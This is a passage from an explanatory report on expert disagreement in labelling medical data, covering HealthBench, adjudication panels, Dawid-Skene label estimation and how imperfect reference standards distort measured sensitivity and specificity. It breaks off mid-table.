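Another way to divide disagreement is by how it varies between people, cases and occasions. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein do this in *Noise*, their 2021 book on unwanted variation in professional judgement. Suppose two doctors grade the same 100 chatbot answers. If one passes 80 and the other 70, their difference in leniency is *level noise*. If both pass 75 but disagree on which ones, because one is stricter about drug doses and the other about missed referrals, that is *pattern noise*. If a doctor passes an answer on Monday and fails the same answer on Friday, that is *occasion noise*.

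The eye specialists' personal cut-offs create level noise, which a developer could correct by adjusting each expert's threshold. Pattern noise is harder to interpret because experts could differ in their standards or in the mistakes they tend to make. To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, researchers need some doctors to judge the same case twice.

### Doctors grading chatbot answers

In OpenAI's HealthBench, more than one doctor judged whether a chatbot's answer to a health question met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one conversation, one answer and one of 34 criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

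Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgement as 1 if the doctor thought the answer met the criterion and 0 if not. They then fitted a linear mixed model, which starts from the overall average and adds one adjustment for how lenient the doctor is and another for how easy the criterion is to meet. The residual is what remains after these adjustments.

| Source of variation in the labels | Variance | Share |
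|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in how strict doctors generally are and how hard criteria generally are leave 81.8% of the variation in labels unexplained. This residual can include more than disagreement, because the model has no term for the individual case. If both doctors agree that one answer is excellent and another is terrible, the difference between those answers can also end up in the residual.

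When two doctors label the same case yes or no, the variance within a case averages half their rate of disagreement, here about 0.11. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about three quarters of the residual, and the rest is probably differences between answers the doctors agreed on. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole residual as pattern and occasion noise, which seems to overstate that noise. Their main finding still holds after this correction because the doctors' general leniency accounts for only about 4% of the variance within cases.

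Other explanations accounted for little more of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven doctors with unusual grading habits lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. Doctors agreed more about clearly good and clearly bad answers than about middling ones, but the researchers measured quality with the same doctors' labels, which partly guarantees that result.

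The most interesting comparison uses 8,526 cases where a separate group of doctors agreed on what kind of uncertainty the health question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Odds are the disagreements divided by the agreements, so 28 to 72 in the last row. Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Its odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

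Borgohain and Mariathas call missing context "reducible" uncertainty because whoever writes the question could supply it. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, it is "inherent" because the doctors doing the grading can't get it from the material they have. Both definitions are consistent with the fact that more information would help, whereas adding graders wouldn't.

The null result for medical ambiguity comes from doctors grading a chatbot's answers, not making diagnoses. If the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, doctors with different views of the treatment can agree that an answer admitting this is good. But experts may well still disagree when they have to commit to one diagnosis on ambiguous evidence.

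The odds ratio of 2.55 also comes from comparing existing questions, not from an experiment that added context to some of them. It matches the raw percentages, so it doesn't adjust for differences in the criteria doctors applied to each group of questions. If the questions with missing context had harder criteria, that would explain part of the gap. The uncertainty categories together account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, by an approximate measure for yes-or-no outcomes, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even if the questions were better written.

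Another limit is that 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders. A 1–1 tie could mean that one doctor made a mistake or that the profession is evenly divided. If it is evenly divided, two doctors will still agree half the time, and the case will look uncontroversial. No doctor graded the same case twice either, so the analysis can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they extrapolate from pathologists who reread slides of atypia, a very different task.

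### Predicting disagreement from the case

Expert disagreement can be partly predicted from the case itself, so it doesn't come only from random slips. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict from a photograph of the retina whether doctors would disagree about the severity of diabetic retinopathy. Its AUC was 0.78, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen high-disagreement case a higher score than a randomly chosen low-disagreement case 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

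Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement in HealthBench and got an AUC of only 0.58 from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, and 0.485 from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. A retinal photograph can show a reason for disagreement, such as a borderline lesion, but in an open-ended answer experts may disagree about how one sentence fits one criterion, which a summary of the whole text can easily miss.

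The difference between the tasks may be smaller than these figures suggest. Raghu and colleagues trained a network built for images on a large image collection, whereas the HealthBench analysis fitted a simple model to general-purpose embeddings. A stronger model might find a pattern in the HealthBench data. Disagreement can also be predictable when the case isn't ambiguous. If a tiny bulge in a blood vessel is so faint that half of all doctors miss it, a network could learn to predict the disagreement, but the bulge is still there and the doctors who missed it are wrong.

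A model's uncertainty is also a poor measure of how much experts disagree. Suppose two patients have identical-looking photographs, but the doctors can also read their medical records, and every doctor gives the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3. A network that predicts grades from the photograph alone will give each grade a probability of 50% for both patients. Those probabilities imply a 50% chance (1 − 0.5² − 0.5²) that two doctors differ, but the doctors never differ about either patient. Raghu and colleagues proved that estimating disagreement this way is biased whenever doctors have information that the model lacks, and they got better results by training the network to predict disagreement directly.

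### Is there one right label?

Most test sets store one label per case, on the assumption that the label records a fact that doesn't depend on who is looking, such as whether the patient has cancer. On this view, when two labellers give incompatible labels, at least one is wrong. A good procedure, such as an expert panel, is right more often than a single labeller, so the test should keep the panel's label and discard the others as errors.

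In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption of a single truth. They trace disagreement to ambiguous content, unclear guidelines and differences between labellers. If they are right, competent people can give different labels without anyone making a mistake. The spread of labels can then show, for example, that a case is borderline. Reducing the labels to one discards that information, and a system that gives a defensible minority answer is marked wrong. Valerio Basile and colleagues concluded in 2021 that evaluation should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. Barbara Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for differences that others treat as noise.

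Reducing experts' grades to a single label loses information about how much they disagreed. Raghu and colleagues show two retinal photographs, one that every doctor graded 1 and one whose grades varied widely. After discussion, a panel gave both a grade of 1. A test that keeps only the panel's grade treats the two photographs as equally certain. Gitau makes the same complaint about majority votes on bone marrow cells, which give a borderline cell a definite label.

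Defenders of a single label can reply that keeping every expert's label preserves mistakes as well as information. The share of experts who choose a label also isn't the probability that it's right. If three out of ten radiologists see cancer, that doesn't mean the patient has a 30% chance of having it, because the other seven may share a blind spot. This reply is convincing wherever someone could check the answer by other means, as with cancer or a pedestrian in the road, because such cases have one right label and the experts' opinions are only evidence about it.

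Even then, a panel may be unable to find the right label. The patient with the skin growth either has melanoma or doesn't, but six dermatologists can't settle the question by discussion if the photograph doesn't contain the information they need. The individual labels are still worth keeping because disagreement among them is a sign that the panel's answer is unreliable. That disagreement reflects the experts' uncertainty and doesn't mean that more than one diagnosis is correct.

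Plus disease and atypia are different because each shades gradually into normal, and experts choose where to draw the line. A label is therefore right or wrong only relative to a definition. Until experts agree on one, Aroyo and Welty's argument against a single label is stronger. Once they do, the argument for a single label applies again. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues suggest recording severity as a continuous score, which would preserve what their experts already agreed on.

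The argument for keeping disagreement is strongest when the label is a value judgement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, attributes disagreement between its experts to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging their scores can't resolve it. A definition would produce agreement here too, but whoever wrote it would have to choose one philosophy over another.

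One test can include both questions that have a right answer and questions on which experts can reasonably differ. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, consider software that writes up a patient's visit. The note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns or it doesn't, so doctors who disagree about that should settle who is right. But they can reasonably disagree about whether the note is complete enough, and the test should keep their separate answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues want developers to state which kind of disagreement each criterion produces, and whether a different defensible label would change the conclusions.

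## Panels, adjudication and statistical estimates of the truth

When experts disagree about a case that has one right answer, a developer still needs a single label to score the system against. The developer can take a vote, have the experts discuss the case, or estimate statistically which of them to believe. Each method can remove an error that only some of the experts made, but usually not one that they all made, because their answers give no sign of it.

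### Four ways to reach one label

The simplest method is to rely on one senior reader. This is cheap, but without other readers there are no disagreements to show where that reader may be wrong.

A developer can instead take the majority vote of several readers who work independently. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a test of the CheXNeXt algorithm, three chest specialists checked 420 X-rays for 14 findings, and their majority vote was the reference standard. When a scale has more than two grades, a vote may produce no majority. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* had three ophthalmologists grade 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale and excluded any eye that got three different grades. Those eyes were probably among the hardest to grade, and leaving out hard cases tends to make a system look more accurate than it is.

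Some studies use two readers and bring in a third as arbiter when they disagree. In the protocol for a fracture-detection study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, two radiologists read each of 500 X-rays. A more senior radiologist decides the disputed ones, and a meeting deals with any serious discrepancies that remain. In discussion to consensus, the readers label the cases independently and then talk through the disputed ones until they agree. Arbitration and discussion are both called adjudication.

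Adjudicators normally look only at disputed cases, so they can't correct errors that the readers share. Suppose two readers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent. The adjudicator sees the 32% of cases on which they disagree, but not the 4% on which both are wrong. Even an adjudicator who never makes a mistake can therefore raise the accuracy of the labels only to 96%. One who is also right on 80% of cases, with independent errors, raises it to 89.6%.

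### The arithmetic of voting

A majority vote of three such readers is also right on 89.6% of cases. All three are right on 51.2% (0.8³), and exactly two on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With nine readers, the majority is right on 98.0%.

Voting helps only if each reader is right more often than not. If a fracture is so faint that each reader has a 40% chance of spotting it, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. For such findings it can be better to call the case positive if any reader does. Three readers would then catch 78% of the faint fractures, but the label would also include every reader's false alarms.

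The gain from voting also shrinks when readers' errors have a common cause. Suppose every reader gets the same 10% of cases wrong, perhaps because the tumour lies behind the heart. On the other 90%, their errors are independent, and each reader is right often enough to be 80% accurate overall.

| Readers voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if 10% of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
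| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% |

A developer who looked at one reader's accuracy couldn't tell these two situations apart. In the last column, adding readers after the first few barely helps, and it makes a unanimous verdict less reliable. If errors are independent, a unanimous panel of nine is almost certainly right. If 10% of cases mislead everyone, a unanimous panel of three is right 86% of the time and a unanimous panel of nine only 76%. Nine readers all agree on an ordinary case less often than three do, so misleading cases make up a larger share of their unanimous verdicts.

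### What discussion finds that a vote misses

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared a majority vote with a discussion among the same three retina specialists. The specialists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale, then discussed every photograph on which their grades differed. The consensus differed from the majority grade in 113 photographs and was more severe in 97 of them.

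The consensus reached through discussion was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9%), while individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. The vote was much less accurate on mild disease, where 58 of 125 cases were classified as healthy.

Three ophthalmologists who weren't on the panel graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist examined each of these disagreements to find the reason. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, an early sign of the disease. In another 20%, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, and usually the ophthalmologists had mistaken an artefact for disease. Dust on a lens leaves the same spot on many photographs, so it can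 cause the same mistake repeatedly.

The specialists also changed their definitions as they went. They found the standard grading scale unclear on some points, such as whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages is moderate or severe. Many disputes ended once they agreed on a more precise rule. Some of the 113 changes may reflect a new rule rather than an overlooked lesion. The specialists said they had been more precise than they would be in everyday practice.

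Even this consensus leaves some errors in place, because the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three missed a lesion, the reference standard records a healthy eye. This would happen in about 1% of eyes with moderate or worse disease if the specialists' misses were independent, and more often if the misses had a common cause, but the study can't show how much more often.

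Krause and colleagues also used adjudicated grades to develop a model. They trained it on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used the adjudicated grades, which covered 3,737 photographs, only to choose settings such as image resolution. The table gives each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranked eyes with moderate or worse disease above the rest.

| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model, sharper images | Final model |
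|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Sharper images seem to improve the model more when the consensus is the reference standard, especially for detecting mild or worse disease. For that task, they raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers scored the model against the consensus, but by only about 1% when they scored it against the majority vote. Microaneurysms probably explain this. One may fill a single pixel or less in the coarser images and about seven in the sharper ones, so sharper images let the model detect more of them. But detecting a microaneurysm that the majority missed doesn't raise the model's score against the majority vote. A team with only majority labels might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worthwhile.

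Krause and colleagues conclude that a small set of adjudicated grades can substantially improve a model. Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the final model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer network design. They didn't tune a second version on majority labels for comparison.

### Would another panel give the same label?

A panel can reach a consensus that a different panel would reject. Duggan and colleagues could check this because they had two separate panels of three radiologists for each chest X-ray. Each panel discussed its disputed cases through anonymous written comments, so that no one could dominate by seniority. The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds and decided the rest by majority vote. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists and between the two panels under three ways of combining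 opinions.

| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

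Voting improved agreement on every finding, but discussion improved it further for only some, most of all fractures and fluid. Radiologists mostly disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked them, and they quickly accepted a fracture once a colleague pointed it out. That is also why the "any reader" rule works so well for fractures. In another case, only one of three radiologists thought the heart was enlarged, but that radiologist measured it and persuaded the other two.

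For nodules, discussion made the panels agree less. One panel tended to end its discussions with a "hedge", an answer between present and absent, which the analysis counted as present. On one X-ray, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions, either of which would look like a settled label in a test set.

Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans or patient outcomes to compare with the labels, so the table shows how repeatable each method is but not how accurate it is.

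Panels of retina specialists have agreed with one another much more closely. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels, each of three specialists, grade the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The members of the other four worked remotely on their own schedules, reviewing disputed photographs in turn until they agreed. Weighted kappa between the in-person panel and each remote panel ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. Two of the remote panels used a checklist of features, such as particular kinds of lesion. They needed fewer rounds to agree than the other two, but overall their grades were no closer to the in-person panel's.

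These weighted kappas aren't directly comparable with the alphas for chest X-rays, but they suggest that a developer can replace meetings with a cheaper remote procedure when the task has a well-established scale and the readers specialize in it.

### When the choice of adjudicator changes the benchmark

Discussion is harder to organise for long texts, where annotators may not notice an error. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Annotators checked each section of an answer for factual errors, and GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Medical experts adjudicated these sections using their training, and professional fact-checkers did so separately by looking for published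 evidence.

The table shows how GPT-5 scored as an error detector against three versions of the reference standard. Precision is the share of the sections GPT-5 flagged that the reference standard counts as errors. Recall is the share of the sections counted as errors by the reference standard that GPT-5 flagged.

| Reference standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on which all annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
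| The same, plus medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |

Without adjudication, almost everything GPT-5 flagged appears to be a false alarm, because the annotators had unanimously found an error in only six sections. The adjudicators decided that most of the other sections it flagged did contain errors. Using medical experts rather than fact-checkers as adjudicators changed recall by nine percentage points. It also changed the human annotators' precision, which was 87% by the experts' decisions and 75% by the fact-checkers'.

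The adjudicators also often disagreed with their own colleagues. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called almost everything an error. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating one adjudicator's decision as final.

GPT-5's scores are probably too high. GPT-5 helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw, so an error that both it and the annotators missed usually counts as correct text. The adjudicators also read comments from GPT-5 and the annotators before giving their final answer, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. Both precision and recall were lower when Cecil and Freedman scored new runs of GPT-5 whose findings hadn't gone to adjudicators.

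### Estimating the truth from the votes

A majority vote gives every reader the same weight, but a developer who knew how often each reader was wrong could give more weight to the better ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the right answers together when neither is known. Their method is a *latent class model*, in which each case belongs to a class, such as diseased or healthy, that nobody observes directly. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the model's two sets of parameters, one for the prevalence of each class and one for how often each reader gives each label to cases in each class.

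Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and three readers examine all their X-rays. Reader A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. Readers B and C each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The three readers' errors are independent. The developer knows only the readers' votes.

The procedure begins with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. Here the majority calls 276 X-rays positive and 724 negative.

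The next step is to estimate each reader's error rates as if those guesses were correct. Reader A agreed with 262 of the 276 positive guesses (94.9%) and 687 of the 724 negative guesses (also 94.9%). Readers B and C each agreed with 77.9% of the positive guesses and 91.0% of the negative ones.

The procedure then uses these rates to update the labels. On 37 X-rays, A voted positive and both B and C voted negative. To find the chance that such a case is positive, multiply the prevalence by the probability of each vote if the patient has the disease, then do the same for a healthy patient:

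diseased: 0.276 × 0.949 × 0.221 × 0.221 = 0.0128

healthy: 0.724 × 0.051 × 0.910 × 0.910 = 0.0306

The first number is about 29% of the total, so each of these X-rays now has a 29% chance of being positive instead of 0%. In the next round, the procedure estimates the error rates again, counting each X-ray as 0.29 of a positive case and 0.71 of a negative one. A's estimated specificity rises, so A's positive votes become stronger evidence and the labels change again. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing.

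| Who voted positive | X-rays | Majority label | Chance of disease after one round | Chance of disease at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 140 | positive | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| A and one other | 122 | positive | 94% | 98% |
| B and C only | 14 | positive | 61% | 51% |
| A only | 37 | negative | 29% | 69% |
| B or C only | 130 | negative | 4% | 5% |
| Nobody | 557 | negative | 0.1% | 0.2% |

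For the 37 disputed X-rays, the estimated probability that A is right passes 50% in the fifth round and settles at 69%, so the final labels side with A against the majority. The estimated error rates end up almost equal to the true ones. The final labels are right on 97.1% of cases, compared with 95.7% for the majority vote. Reader A alone would also have scored 97.1%, but the procedure identified A as the most reliable reader without using an answer key.

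A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows similar gains. With three labels per item from a mix of expert and mediocre annotators, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.7% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 85.4%. The gap widened when the simulation included two annotators who were usually wrong and annotators made more errors on one class than on the other. Dawid-Skene then recovered 88.1% and majority vote 79.4%. Majority vote doesn't adjust for uneven errors, such as those of a reader who often misses disease but rarely raises a false alarm.

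### What the estimate depends on

The votes determine a unique answer only under certain conditions. Three readers answering yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes. The shares of the eight combinations must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. With two readers, there are three independent numbers and five unknowns, so many different answers fit equally well.

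Even with three readers, a second solution fits the votes just as well, one that swaps "diseased" and "healthy" and makes every reader wrong most of the time. Researchers rule it out by assuming that readers do better than chance. Pullin and colleagues build in a mild assumption that readers are right about 60% of the time. This also helps because the original method often estimates an error rate of exactly zero, which few readers achieve.

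The most important condition is that the readers' errors are independent. With three readers, the developer can't check this, because estimating the seven unknowns uses up all seven numbers. Four readers give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves some room to test for shared errors. But a model that allows for every possible kind of shared error has too many unknowns to estimate from the data. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) met this problem in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* when they added dependence between diagnostic tests. The developer therefore has to know something about the readers beforehand, such as which of them trained together.

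Suppose the readers are not independent, and reader C copies every answer from B, mistakes included. B and C now outvote A whenever A disagrees, so the first guess at the true labels is B's set of answers. Measured against that guess, B and C are perfect, while A appears to be right on 82.3% of cases but is really right on 97.1%. Updating the labels changes nothing, so the procedure ends after one round with A rated the worst of the three and final labels that are right on only 84% of cases.

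No amount of extra data would correct this, because the solution already fits the votes perfectly and the method cannot distinguish two readers who agree because they are right from two who agree because they make the same mistakes. A majority vote would produce the same labels, but without the estimate that B and C never err.

Readers rarely copy each other outright, but weaker dependence can also bias estimates of their accuracy. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five medical tests on 500 people, with four of the tests tending to err on the same people. Models that assumed independence gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty intervals missed the true values too often. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers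 aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations.

AI judges are especially likely to share errors, because many learned from the same data. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that adding judges may not help. In their example, every judge is better than a coin flip, but on some cases the judges go wrong as a group. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so it gets a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges vote. A method that accounts for the pattern of dependence can get almost all cases right, but someone has to supply or estimate that pattern.

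One way to do so is to count a group of similar judges as roughly one vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) does this for AI agents built on the same underlying model. It also reports that such a group is harder to detect from its shared errors when it is the majority. B and C form such a majority, and detection matters most in that case.

Shared errors may also help explain why these methods tend to be overconfident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 datasets with human labels. The Dawid-Skene method was overconfident on average, while majority vote, with the share of votes taken as its confidence, was underconfident. For example, a two-to-one vote gives a confidence of 67%, but the majority is right 80% of the time if the readers are 80% accurate, their errors are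 independent and both answers are equally common. To use either method's confidence as a probability, a developer needs some cases with known answers to correct it.

### How developers build panels in practice

Many approved devices were tested using simpler methods than these. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the published evidence for 36 AI products that analyse eye images and are approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. It found 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy.

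| Graders per dataset | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not stated | 54 | 32% |

Only a quarter of the datasets clearly had enough graders for a majority vote or a Dawid-Skene estimate. When graders disagreed, some studies resolved the disagreement by discussion, some by a vote and some by referring it to a senior clinician. Some studies with a single grader brought in an adjudicator only when the device and the grader disagreed, so any mistake they shared went uncorrected. Most studies gave the graders' profession, but many described their experience only with words such as "trained" or "expert".

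Reporting is also incomplete for chest X-rays. Duncan, Kidd and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of algorithms for cancers of the chest and found that 37% did not fully report how they had established the right answers. For the 54 eye datasets with no stated number of graders, readers can't tell whether the reference standard was a panel's consensus or one person's opinion.

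## How an imperfect reference distorts measured accuracy

A reference standard can be right about 94.5% of patients and still make a flawless model look poor at finding disease. The size of the distortion depends mainly on how rare the disease is and how many of the reference's mistakes a model repeats.

### A perfect model that seems to miss a third of cancers

Suppose a panel with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with lung cancer. The panel finds 90 of the cancers and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 X-rays from patients without it. It therefore labels 135 X-rays positive, and a third of those labels are wrong.

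A model that makes no mistakes flags the 100 patients with cancer. These include only 90 of the 135 patients the panel labels positive, so the model's measured sensitivity is 66.7%. It also clears 855 of the 865 patients the panel labels negative, for a measured specificity of 98.8%.

Two weaker models take the same test. One has the panel's error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and the other copies all of the panel's answers.

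| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| As good as the panel, independent errors | 90% | 95% | 61.7% | 94.0% |
| Copy of the panel | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who trusted this test would choose the copy, which misses ten cancers, over the model that misses none.

### The formulas

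Measured sensitivity is the share of the reference's positives that the model also flags. Those positives are a mixture. In the example, two thirds of them have cancer, and the model flags these at its true sensitivity. The other third are healthy, and the model flags them only when it raises a false alarm of its own. If the model's errors are independent of the reference's, then

measured sensitivity = A × sensitivity + (1 − A) × (1 − specificity)

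Here A is the share of the reference's positives that really have the condition:

A = (prevalence × reference sensitivity) / (prevalence × reference sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − reference specificity))

For the second model in the table, this gives 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 5%, or 61.7%. Measured specificity works the same way, with B as the share of the reference's negatives that really lack the condition (855/865 in the example):

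measured specificity = B × specificity + (1 − B) × (1 − sensitivity)

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) shows that a model's measured sensitivity falls short of its true value by (1 − A) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Here A is the share of the reference's positives that are truly positive, and sensitivity and specificity are the model's true values. For any model better than chance, this shortfall is zero only if the reference produces no false positives. The reference's poor specificity therefore lowers the model's measured sensitivity, and its poor sensitivity lowers the model's measured specificity.

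The formulas imply two problems for anyone who uses the score to improve a model. First, the score understates real progress, because a ten-point gain in sensitivity raises measured sensitivity by only 6.7 points. Second, extra false alarms also raise measured sensitivity, because some of them coincide with the panel's. If the perfect model's specificity fell to 90%, its measured sensitivity would rise from 66.7% to 70%.

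### Why rare conditions are worse

As a condition becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the reference's positives. The table shows how the perfect model scores when the same panel, with the same skill, labels different populations.

| Prevalence | Panel's positives that are real | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
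| 1% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 99.99% |

Developers often test a model on a set with many positive cases and then monitor it in a clinic where few patients are ill. In this example, measured sensitivity would fall from 94.7% on a balanced test set to 15.4% in a population with 1% prevalence. The model would appear to have failed in the clinic, although it made no mistakes in either setting.

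*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem for labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. At 10% prevalence, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity gave a perfect image model a measured sensitivity of about 53%. (The abstract links this figure to 95% specificity, but the results and the arithmetic support 90%.) At 90% prevalence, labels that missed 10% of the positives instead reduced the model's measured specificity to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues advise teams that label rare findings to write prompts that prioritize avoiding false positives, even if the labels then miss some cases.

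A link between measured accuracy and prevalence can also be a sign of a faulty reference. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each, with prevalence between 10% and 90%. When the reference was perfect, measured sensitivity and specificity had no relation to prevalence. When it was imperfect, measured sensitivity rose steeply with the share of patients the reference classified as positive (a rank correlation of about 0.86), and measured specificity fell even more consistently. If a product's sensitivity is higher at hospitals with more disease, errors in the labels may be the cause. But Lu and colleagues also found that a perfect reference can produce such a pattern if a patient characteristic affects both the risk of disease and how easily the test detects it.

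Switching to another summary score doesn't avoid the problem. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) examined F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the system's answers and the reference's. Both varied with prevalence when the reference was imperfect. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity could get a Matthews correlation close to zero on very unbalanced data, which might lead a developer to discard a usable system.

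### When the model and the reference err together

A model that copies the panel avoids all these penalties because it makes the same errors as the panel. Most real systems fall somewhere between this copy and a model whose errors are independent of the panel's, and a covariance term describes where each system falls.

Among patients who have the condition, let c₁ be the share that both the model and the reference find, minus the share they would both find if their errors were independent. Among patients who don't have it, let c₀ be the corresponding difference for joint false alarms. Subtil and colleagues show that the formula for measured sensitivity then gains one term:

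added sensitivity = (prevalence × c₁ + (1 − prevalence) × c₀) / (share of cases the reference calls positive)

Measured specificity rises by the same amount divided by the share of cases with a negative reference label. For the copy, c₁ is 0.09 and c₀ is 0.0475. The increase is 38.3 percentage points, which raises measured specificity from the independent model's 61.7% to 100%.

Covariance is positive when, for example, the model and the reference both find severe disease more easily than mild disease. It can also be negative when each is good at finding patients that the other tends to miss. They then agree less often than they would if their errors were independent, and the measured figures fall even lower.

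Positively dependent errors in a test and its reference can make the test look either better or worse than it is. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, after some researchers had argued that such errors always make the test look better. In their example, the test and the reference both have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's measured sensitivity is then too low when the condition is rare and too high when it is common, and the reverse is true of its measured specificity.

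A covariance of 0.08 in both groups, half the largest possible value, reproduces this pattern. The test and the reference then both miss 12 of 100 patients with the condition, compared with 4 if their errors were independent.

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity, independent errors | Measured sensitivity, shared errors | Measured specificity, independent errors | Measured specificity, shared errors |
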